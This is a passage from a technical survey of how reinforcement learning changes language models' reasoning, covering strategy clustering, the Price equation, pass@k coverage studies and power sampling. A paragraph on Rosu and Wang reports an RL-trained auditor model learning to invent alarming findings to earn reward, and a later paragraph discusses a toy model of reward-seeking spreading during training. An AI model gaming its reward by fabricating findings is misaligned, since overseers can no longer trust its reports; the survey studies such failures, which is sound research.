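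Fixed clusters make checkpoints comparable, but they are poorly suited to finding new strategies. If RL produced a new approach, the program would assign its responses to the nearest old cluster, and the approach would look like a change in the frequency of an existing one. To catch such cases, researchers could flag responses that lie unusually far from every cluster and read them. The five strategies are also broad enough to apply across many mathematics problems, so a change such as the switch to binary search could easily happen within one of them.

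The clusters were useful for training. Cui and colleagues built PSRA, an algorithm that divides its samples among the five instructions and the plain prompt, then trains the model to use the successful approaches without the instruction. PSRA solved 26% of the initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO, so ordinary sampling had missed some usable strategies.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, combined a language model's judgement with clustering. They used RL to train Claude Haiku 4.5 as an *auditor*, a model that questions other models to find hidden problem behaviours. A small model wrote a one-paragraph summary of the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, and a program embedded and clustered the summaries. The researchers ended up with 14 types of strategy and tracked how often each appeared during training. Embedding a summary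 instead of the full transcript removes much of the transcript's length and layout, but passes on any mistakes in the summary.

### Tasks with known strategies

Measuring how often these methods mislabel responses requires knowing the correct labels. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, built a benchmark that provides them. Its six families of tasks include adding up lists, sorting, finding paths through grids and solving linear equations. A program can parse each solution, check it and identify the strategy. For example, it can identify a sorting algorithm from the order in which the algorithm moves the items.

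Altabaa and Lafferty used the benchmark to test whether a model can separate its own strategies without seeing the labels. They split the base model's response distribution into a *router*, which chooses a hidden code $z$ for the question, and a *generator*, which writes the response given that code:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int r(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid x, z)\, dz$$

The usual training objective for such models fails here. The generator starts as a copy of the base model, which already produces the right mixture of responses, so the generator can reach the optimum without using $z$. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore gave more weight to tokens to which the base model assigned low probability. Suppose a 100-token response has one token with probability 0.5, where the strategy branches, and 99 tokens with probability 0.99. If weight is proportional to negative log-probability, the branching token gets about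 41% of the weight instead of 1%. With this weighting, the trained code matched the known strategies and kept the same meaning across questions.

Strategy information could also be read from the base model's hidden states before this training, which supports the approach of Cui and colleagues. However, a token can also be surprising because of its wording. If a model gives "First" and "Alright" similar probabilities, either one will be somewhat surprising, so on ordinary text the code could record phrasing rather than strategy.

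Altabaa and Lafferty leave RL to future work, but their benchmark would suit the question. Because a program does the labeling, researchers could draw thousands of samples and measure the exact mix of strategies before and after RL without a judge. They could also remove one strategy from the training data and test whether RL brings it back.

### Checking and backtracking

A *behaviour*, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, can occur within any strategy. RL can therefore make a behaviour more common even if the mix of strategies stays the same.

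Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four such behaviours: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen, which already showed the behaviours before RL, improved much more than Llama, which mostly did not show them. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained the behaviours, RL improved it about as much as it improved Qwen.

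Examples with wrong answers worked nearly as well, as long as they showed the behaviours, so the benefit did not come mainly from copying correct solutions. This is good evidence that RL builds on habits a model already has, and that the same RL may fail to produce those habits in a model where they are rare. The result covers only small models, one game and limited training, so RL might still produce them under other conditions.

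A much larger run has revived the claim that such behaviours arise from RL. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a trillion-parameter base model without human-annotated reasoning examples. They report that a "discovery" phase expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and that a longer "sharpening" phase then refined the model within that range. They also report that the model spontaneously developed self-verification, parallel reasoning, structured formatting, anthropomorphism and "context anxiety", which usually means that a model rushes to finish as it nears its length limit.

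Because this training used no human-annotated examples, the model cannot have learned these behaviours during it by imitating people's solutions. The base model may, however, already have had them from pretraining. Tang and colleagues' own description suggests this. They write that discovery "unlocks dormant pathways", and that the base model gives reasoning tokens very low probabilities, which the early training has to amplify aggressively. In the terms used here, this is reweighting of rare behaviour. Their claim that the behaviours are spontaneous is compatible with reweighting if "spontaneous" means only that nobody supplied examples or rewarded the behaviours by name.

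The training recipe also favoured some kinds of response over others, even though the reward did not mention them:

- **Length.** The first RL stage added up the training signal over all tokens in a response, so long correct responses got more weight. Tang and colleagues did this deliberately to encourage longer reasoning, which leaves more room for checking.
- **Conciseness.** They then collected the model's shortest correct responses, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. The later RL stages therefore started from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, though on its own kind of output.
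- **Length limits.** The maximum response length rose gradually during training. A response that hits the limit before giving its answer can't earn the reward, so a habit of hurrying near the limit would pay off.

Discovery followed by sharpening can also result from reweighting alone. Suppose the base model uses a successful strategy in 0.1% of its responses and a less successful one in the rest. A sample of 16 responses will contain the better strategy only 1.6% of the time. As RL makes that strategy more common, more samples contain both, until it reaches 99.9% and samples usually contain just one strategy again. The observed variety grows and then shrinks, although the model had both strategies from the start. The phases reported by Tang and colleagues are therefore a useful description of training, but they don't establish whether the discovered behaviours were new. Testing that would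 require searching for each behaviour in a very large number of base-model responses generated with the same prompt.

### Why a trait becomes more common

Strategies and behaviours are *traits*, properties that a response has or lacks, or has to some degree. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits during RL with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. The equation relates a trait's spread to how strongly the trait is associated with having more offspring. In RL, responses take the place of organisms.

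Let $s(y)$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it lacks it, and let $w(y)$ be the response's new probability divided by its old one. The trait's old frequency is the average of $s$, and its new frequency is the average of $ws$, both under the old model. The average of $w$ is 1, because the new probabilities must also sum to one. The change in frequency is therefore

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

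A trait becomes more common if responses that have it gain probability on average relative to those that don't, whether or not the trait helped produce the right answer.

In the AIME example, 4 of 16 responses were correct. Suppose 3 of those 4 and 3 of the 12 wrong ones open with "Alright", for a frequency of 37.5%. If an update multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.3 and that of each wrong response by 0.9, the frequency rises to 41.25%. If training continues until all responses are correct, and the correct ones keep their relative proportions, it reaches 75%. The opening can therefore double in frequency without contributing to the solutions. Checking for double counting would spread in the same way if it had the same distribution, so a trait's growth during RL is not evidence that it improves reasoning.

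*Trait Hitchhiking* first tests the equation in simulated GRPO training, where each action has a hidden quality that determines its reward and a trait correlated with that quality. The equation predicts the trait's frequency very closely. If no action has the trait at the start, the frequency stays at zero however strong the intended correlation. The study then applies the equation to RL on small language models.

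When $w$ is defined as the ratio of new to old probabilities, the close fit is guaranteed, because the equation is then an identity that holds for any two models, whatever caused the change. The equation makes a prediction only if $w$ is calculated from something known before the update, such as the rewards. The rule about absent traits has the same limits as the support argument, because a language model gives every response a probability above zero.

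GRPO compares each response only with others to the same question, so what matters is whether a trait correlates with correctness among those responses. Suppose that on easy questions 90% of responses are correct and 80% have some trait, while on hard questions the figures are 10% and 20%, and that the trait is unrelated to correctness within either kind of question. With equal numbers of both, responses with the trait are correct 74% of the time and those without it 26% of the time. GRPO still puts no direct pressure on the trait, so the pooled figures would be misleading evidence of why it spread.

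Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, bases a wider research programme on this kind of accounting. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested TSD on several models and RL pipelines. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits. If developers know which pressure makes such a trait spread, they can change that pressure instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

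The auditors that Rosu and Wang trained show what this could involve. An early reward gave higher scores for more concerning findings, and the auditor learned to invent alarming ones. In terms of the Price equation, inventing findings correlated with high reward, so it became more common. The researchers switched to a reward that compared two investigations of the same model, and they included models with nothing to find. They found that the comparison was harder to exploit and that the models with nothing to find were necessary to keep false alarms rare. Measuring the trait's correlation with reward might have revealed the problem before the auditor learned to invent findings.

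Unwanted traits can also spread to tasks that the reward didn't cover. On a tool-use test, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered one request with a single tool call. After Cheng and colleagues trained it on mathematics, the model made the same call, then made up further interaction and repeated the call, which made the response incorrect. One example isn't enough to identify the cause, but a correlation measured only on the mathematics problems would not have predicted this failure.

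How common a trait becomes depends on its initial frequency as well as on selection. In Redwood Research's *behavioral selection model*, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, but its prior probability also affects the outcome. *Physics of RL* explores the balance between the two with a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to obtain reward rather than about the task itself. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the RL tasks are diverse enough, plausibly because it can be reinforced on every task, while a habit suited to one task is reinforced only on that task. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more diverse the tasks must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The result is still a hypothesis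 for real models.

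## Repeated sampling: which problems each model can solve at all

Sorting responses by strategy requires a judge, whose standards affect the result. It is simpler to check only whether each response is correct. Researchers sample each model hundreds of times on the same problem and count the problems it solves at least once. In mathematics, the base model usually solves about as many problems as the RL-tuned model, or more. This is the best-known evidence that RL only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. But on some tasks that the base model rarely solves, the RL-tuned model is still well ahead after 1,024 attempts.

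### Estimating pass@k

When $k$ is large, researchers often call pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ responses solves, *coverage* and use it as an estimate of what a model can solve at all. Drawing only $k$ responses per problem gives a noisy estimate. It is better to draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ responses contains at least one of them:

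$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups without a correct response. If one of four responses is correct, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 44%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, there is only one group, so one correct response is enough for the problem to count as solved.

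A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and this average can fall while accuracy rises. Here is an invented benchmark with two problems:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| RL-tuned model | 90% | 0.05% | 45% | 56% |

RL has made problem A much easier and problem B twenty times harder. The improvement on A doesn't raise pass@256, because the base model was already practically certain to solve A within 256 attempts. The loss on B hardly affects pass@1 but accounts for nearly all of the difference in pass@256. The base model's pass@k overtakes the RL model's at five attempts.

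### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues ran the most influential comparison of this kind, which won a Best Paper Runner-up award at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It covered three kinds of task:

| Task | Models before RL | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH subset, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
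| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista and MathVision, without multiple-choice questions |

In mathematics, RL started directly from pretrained models, while the programming and visual models had already been through other training before RL. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6. The largest $k$ was 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AIME and AMC, and 128 on most of the larger mathematics sets.

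The RL-tuned models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. On the 2024 AIME, RL's initial lead of nearly 30 points disappeared as $k$ increased. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

The two models also solved largely the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-tuned successor solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-tuned model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues concluded from this overlap and the perplexity analysis described earlier that the base model sets an upper limit on what its RL-tuned successor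 can do.

They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a longer GRPO run on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
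| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in test accuracy with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 added about 3 points of accuracy but reduced coverage by more than 4 points, or about 36 test problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six did on the MATH subset. These differences are mostly too small to matter, so it is fairer to say that short RL runs leave coverage about the same than that they shrink it.

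Changing the training recipe did not reverse the result. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 raised coverage a little, but the base model still had higher coverage at large $k$. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. In the idealised theory, a weak penalty preserves coverage, so this result is a reason not to apply that theory directly to real runs.

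Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k stayed clearly above the base model's as $k$ grew. So training can improve accuracy without reducing coverage. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to new reasoning patterns from the teacher. But the comparison can't establish whether imitation is a better training method than reward, because only the distilled model received information from a much larger model.

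In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a near-frontier model trained purely with RLVR, and found the same pattern. They also stated their conclusion more cautiously, saying that current RLVR "rarely" expands what a model can solve and that getting RL to discover new strategies is an open challenge.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have an expected pass@1,024 of about 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues more generally that coverage at large $k$ mixes ability with chance when there are few possible answers. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a thousand attempts give them many chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

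Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. A program can hardly pass every test by luck, and the base models caught up in programming too. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. For the AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. They then counted the problems with at least one sound solution:

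| | Base or starting model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Visual reasoning | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These checks suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, but the numbers are small and errors are easy to miss. For example, Yue and colleagues print as correct a base-model response to a problem about 900 residents and their possessions. The response uses a valid formula, but it gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later treats 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right.

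Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced *CoT-Pass@K* (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), which uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a response in $c$ only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version at up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 checked each solution three times, and they calculated the score three ways, counting the reasoning as correct if it passed at least one check, at least two, or all three.

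The base model caught up again by ordinary pass@k, but the RL-tuned model stayed well ahead by CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ on the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs. The 2025 result is more informative because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. RL made less difference on the MATH subset and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and it did not improve results on Minerva.

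One of their examples asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The base model counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners, but the correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. Because the errors cancel exactly, the model may have remembered the answer, which is possible for an exam from 2024.

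The size of the gap depends on the checking model. It was instructed to count missing steps as errors, so it could reject a short but valid solution. This would lower the score of whichever model explains less. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, mainly on difficult problems where the base model's reasoning was flawed. The persistent gap on the 2025 AIME is still good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do on such exams.

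Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses reason soundly, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. In a large group, sound responses then get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. The mechanism fails when an error reliably produces the right answer. In their DAPO run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, but after 180 steps many correct answers to easy training problems still had flawed reasoning. GRPO here selects for a trait that correlates with reward, as in the Price equation. It increases sound reasoning that the model already produces and doesn't by itself create reasoning the base model lacked.

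### Longer training and more varied tasks

In *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on the recipe that periodically replaces the reference model, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged RL does expand the range of problems a model can solve. They suggest that earlier experiments trained models on too few subjects and stopped before the models had explored much.

Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL model on many tasks, including graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On three versions of the task, RL turned a low success rate into a nearly perfect one, but the base model also solved every problem eventually:

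| Graph colouring | Base pass@1 | ProRL pass@1 | Attempts at which the base model's pass@k reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 100% | 64 |
| 15 points | 10% | 100% | 512 |
| Hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 |

On graphs with 20 points, the base model's success rate rounded to zero, while the ProRL model solved 88% of the problems at the first attempt. Wu and colleagues class this as a task where coverage grew, and they list others where it shrank. The difference between the results for 15 and 20 points fits the composition argument, since larger graphs take more steps to colour.

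Coverage fell with additional steps in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, so more training can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during ordinary RLVR and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. A fall in total coverage can therefore hide real gains. The choice of training problems also seems to matter. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks, whereas training on easier problems could lower it.

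Yue and colleagues had suggested that RL might achieve more in tasks where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. With three RL algorithms and several kinds of model, RL-tuned models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) traces a gap between RL-tuned and base models at $k = 64$ to a small set of problems at the limit of what the models could do. These tasks are harder to solve by luck than problems whose answer is a number between 0 and 999. They also take many steps, so the gains could come from combining existing skills.

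### When a problem counts as newly solved

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for 256 GRPO steps on mathematics, science and programming, and tested them on ten benchmarks. They counted the problems that a model failed before RL and solved afterwards, using greedy decoding both times. They called the change *self-distillation* if the starting model had solved the problem in at least one of 16 samples, and *capability gain* if all 16 had failed.

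Models of every size showed some capability gain, but self-distillation accounted for most of the progress. The capability gain probably overstates what was new, because 16 samples can miss problems that the base model solves only rarely. Nath and colleagues therefore distinguish this "effective" gain from "absolute" gain, which they define at a $k$ where further attempts hardly raise pass@k. The effective measure helps identify problems for which training with 16 samples would often find no correct answer, but it doesn't show whether the base model could solve them.

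Drawing more samples can change which problems count as solvable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so most were not very hard for it. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

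Nath and colleagues also developed Guide, a training method that gives the model hints when all its responses to a problem are wrong. Guide samples again with the hints in the prompt, then trains the model to produce the successful responses without them. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, pass@16 was 58.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 67.1% after GRPO and 70.2% after Guide. GPT-4o wrote the hints with access to the reference solutions, so Guide's additional gain may partly come from outside information, as in distillation.

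### Gains and losses at 1,024 attempts

Cheng and colleagues found coverage moving in both directions. They drew 1,024 responses per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base and from Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been through instruction tuning, before and after GRPO on mathematics:

| | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1,024 | Gemma, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
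| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% | 16% → 30% |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, mostly by small amounts. The GPQA results are weak evidence of ability because each question has four options, so random guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice benchmarks for this reason. In contrast to the mathematics results above, Qwen3-8B-Base trained with the paper's self-training method stayed ahead of the untrained model on four mathematics sets at every $k$ up to 128. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the two models'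 curves crossed at $k = 4$.

The AIME changes for Qwen depend on very few responses. Each exam has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 2024 exam, the base model solved two problems that the RL-tuned model missed, one with three correct responses out of 1,024 and the other with one. On the 2025 exam, the RL-tuned model solved two that the base model missed, one with 24 correct responses and the other with one. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a difference of two problems in either direction could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.5$). At 256 attempts, the RL-tuned model was still ahead on the 2024 exam, by 78.9% to 75.9%.

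One of the two lost problems is the octagon question from Wen and colleagues' study. Cheng and colleagues' base model answered it correctly once in 1,024 attempts. If that answer was correct only because errors cancelled out, as Qwen2.5-32B's was, then RL removed a lucky answer rather than an ability to solve the problem.

BoxNet provides much stronger evidence of a gain. In each problem, the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Although Gemma's RL training consisted only of mathematics, afterwards it solved all 16 problems it had solved before, plus 14 more. If gains and losses were equally likely, 14 changes in the same direction would have a probability of about 0.0001. On one of the 14 newly solved problems, Gemma went from no correct responses to 749 out of 1,024. The base model's true success rate on that problem is below 0.29% with 95% confidence, so RL raised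 it at least 250-fold.

In Cheng and colleagues' example, Gemma's plan before RL delivered only the red box, while its plan after RL delivered all three. Both plans were in the required format, so formatting can't explain the difference. Composition is a plausible explanation because the model could already plan at least one delivery, but one pair of responses isn't enough to establish it.

Gemma's accuracy on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it lost 2,819 correct responses on the 16 old problems and gained only 1,011 on the 14 new ones. This is the reverse of the two-problem example at the start of the section. Totals therefore need a breakdown by problem. On CodeContests, a version of Qwen trained on both mathematics and code lost 22 problems and gained 12, one of which went from 0 to 74 correct responses. Reporting only the net loss of ten would hide those gains. *When RLVR Shrinks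 the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model loses alongside its final score.

### Equal attempts are not always equal conditions

An RL-tuned model's responses usually vary less than the base model's at the same **temperature**. On AMC 2023, Yue and colleagues raised the RL-tuned model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy. This improved its coverage slightly, but the base model still led, so lower randomness explains only part of the RL-tuned model's lower coverage. The choice of temperature can also favour one model. Above 1.0, the base model's performance dropped because its text became less coherent, while the RL-tuned model's stayed fairly stable.

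**Output limits** can also distort the comparison. Cheng and colleagues stopped every response at 16,384 tokens, as Yue and colleagues did in their main experiments. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was leading to the correct one. This penalises the model that writes more, which is often the RL-tuned one.

Longer responses also use more computing power, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal computing power. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal algebra proofs, includes a comparison that accounts for this by multiplying model size, average response length and number of samples. A base model and its RL-tuned successor are the same size, so only response length and number of samples matter. If the RL-tuned Qwen's responses were four times as long as the base model's, the fair comparison would be 256 attempts for the RL-tuned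 model against 1,024 for the base model. The RL-tuned model's lead on the 2025 AIME would then become a small deficit, 74.5% to 76.7%. On BoxNet it would still lead by 40% to 34%, and the two would be level only if its responses were about 16 times as long.

Pass@k also depends on being able to recognise a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. A programmer with a complete set of tests can pick out a solution that appears once in 1,024 attempts, but for a student with no answer key, a base model with high coverage may be far less useful than its RL-tuned successor.

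### Why failures don't prove inability

No number of failed attempts can rule out a small success rate, as the earlier example of 8,192 failures showed, and a different temperature or prompt might raise that rate. In the hard version of graph colouring, the base model's pass@k was 98% at 1,024 attempts and 100% at 2,048, so stopping at 1,024 would have made the remaining problems look unsolvable for the base model.

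A rise in coverage at 1,024 attempts shows that success rates on some problems have risen from well below one in a thousand to about that level or higher. It doesn't show how far below they started, and RL could have directly rewarded such rare solutions only if some appeared during training.

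## Trying to reproduce the gain without training the base model

If RL mostly makes a model use abilities it already has, a simpler change should also bring them out. Researchers have tested this by leaving the base model's weights alone and changing how it generates text. They favour its more probable responses, replace some of its tokens or set its first words. On easier mathematics problems, setting two tokens can reproduce RL's whole gain in accuracy, but on competition problems doing so sometimes reproduces only a third. The method that reproduces most of the remaining gain takes hundreds of tokens per response from the RL-tuned model, so it is a much weaker test of what the base model can do alone.

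### The recovery rate

Zhang and colleagues compare such methods by their *recovery rate*, the share of RL's gain in accuracy that a method reproduces:

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{RL}} - a_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $a$ is pass@1. If the base model solves 10% of problems, the RL-tuned model 20% and the altered base model 15%, the recovery rate is 50%. It exceeds 100% when the altered base model beats the RL-tuned one.

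The meaning of a high recovery rate depends on what information the method adds. If a prompt contained the answer, it would recover the whole gain, but we would learn nothing about the base model. A two-word opening that is the same for every problem can't contain a solution, so if it restores the gain, the base model must already have been able to do the rest. Two hundred tokens chosen for a particular problem, however, could contain much of the solution. A low rate is also inconclusive, because a better method might recover more.

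The recovery rate is noisy when the gain from RL is small. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, so an error of one percentage point in the altered model's accuracy changes the recovery rate by about 11 points. Rates for different methods also can't be added together, since two methods may fix the same failures.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

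Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the sharpening idea directly. If an RL-tuned model is only a sharper version of its base model, they reasoned, one should be able to write down the sharper distribution and sample from it without any training. Their candidate is the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

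$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

This formula also gives the optimum of RL with a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the base model's probability and $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$. Power sampling uses no checker and favours responses with high probability under the base model, whereas RLVR favours correct ones. The two should therefore have similar effects only where the likely responses tend to be correct.

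Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose the base model opens with algebra 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time it opens with search and finishes in one of three equally likely ways. The four possible responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. At $\alpha = 4$, the power distribution gives algebra 84%. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 gives it only 16%, because the choice of opening depends only on the 40–60 split. Karan and Du consider this an advantage of power sampling for reasoning, since it avoids openings that are likely in themselves but lead to unlikely continuations. But if all three searches reach the right answer and the algebra does not, power sampling lowers accuracy from 60% to 16%.

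Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du use the *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities. The program drafts a block of text, picks a random position in everything written so far, and has the model rewrite the text from there to the end of the block. It then keeps either the old version or the new one. If the base model writes the new versions at temperature 1, the program always keeps one that is more probable than the old version, and at $\alpha = 4$ it keeps one that is half as probable one time in eight. After several rewrites it moves on to the next block. With 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, a full-length response takes more than 40 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

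Karan and Du tested power sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. It nearly matched GRPO on the MATH subset and beat it on HumanEval, a programming test, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which covers general requests. It also kept more variety, with a much higher pass@k than the GRPO models. The programming result is less impressive because the GRPO models had trained on mathematics, and models trained with RL on programming problems would have been harder to beat.

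Later work mostly reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster sampler for the same distribution, which runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, start the rewrites where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a way to skip blocks that contain little uncertainty. Two critiques that Zhang and colleagues cite are more relevant to what the method proves. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that drawing several ordinary responses and keeping the best-scoring one recovers most of the benefit, and Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that sharpening can make a majority vote less accurate.

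### Power sampling on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Karan and Du's settings on newer models, and added the AIME. The figures are pass@1 in percent:

| | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH subset, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH subset, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
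| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On the MATH subset, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of RL's gain. It made Qwen3-4B succeed more reliably, but not on more problems. With eight attempts at each of the 500 problems, power sampling solved 400 and ordinary sampling solved 408. On the AIME, power sampling brought no meaningful gain over greedy decoding, which uses a small fraction of the compute.

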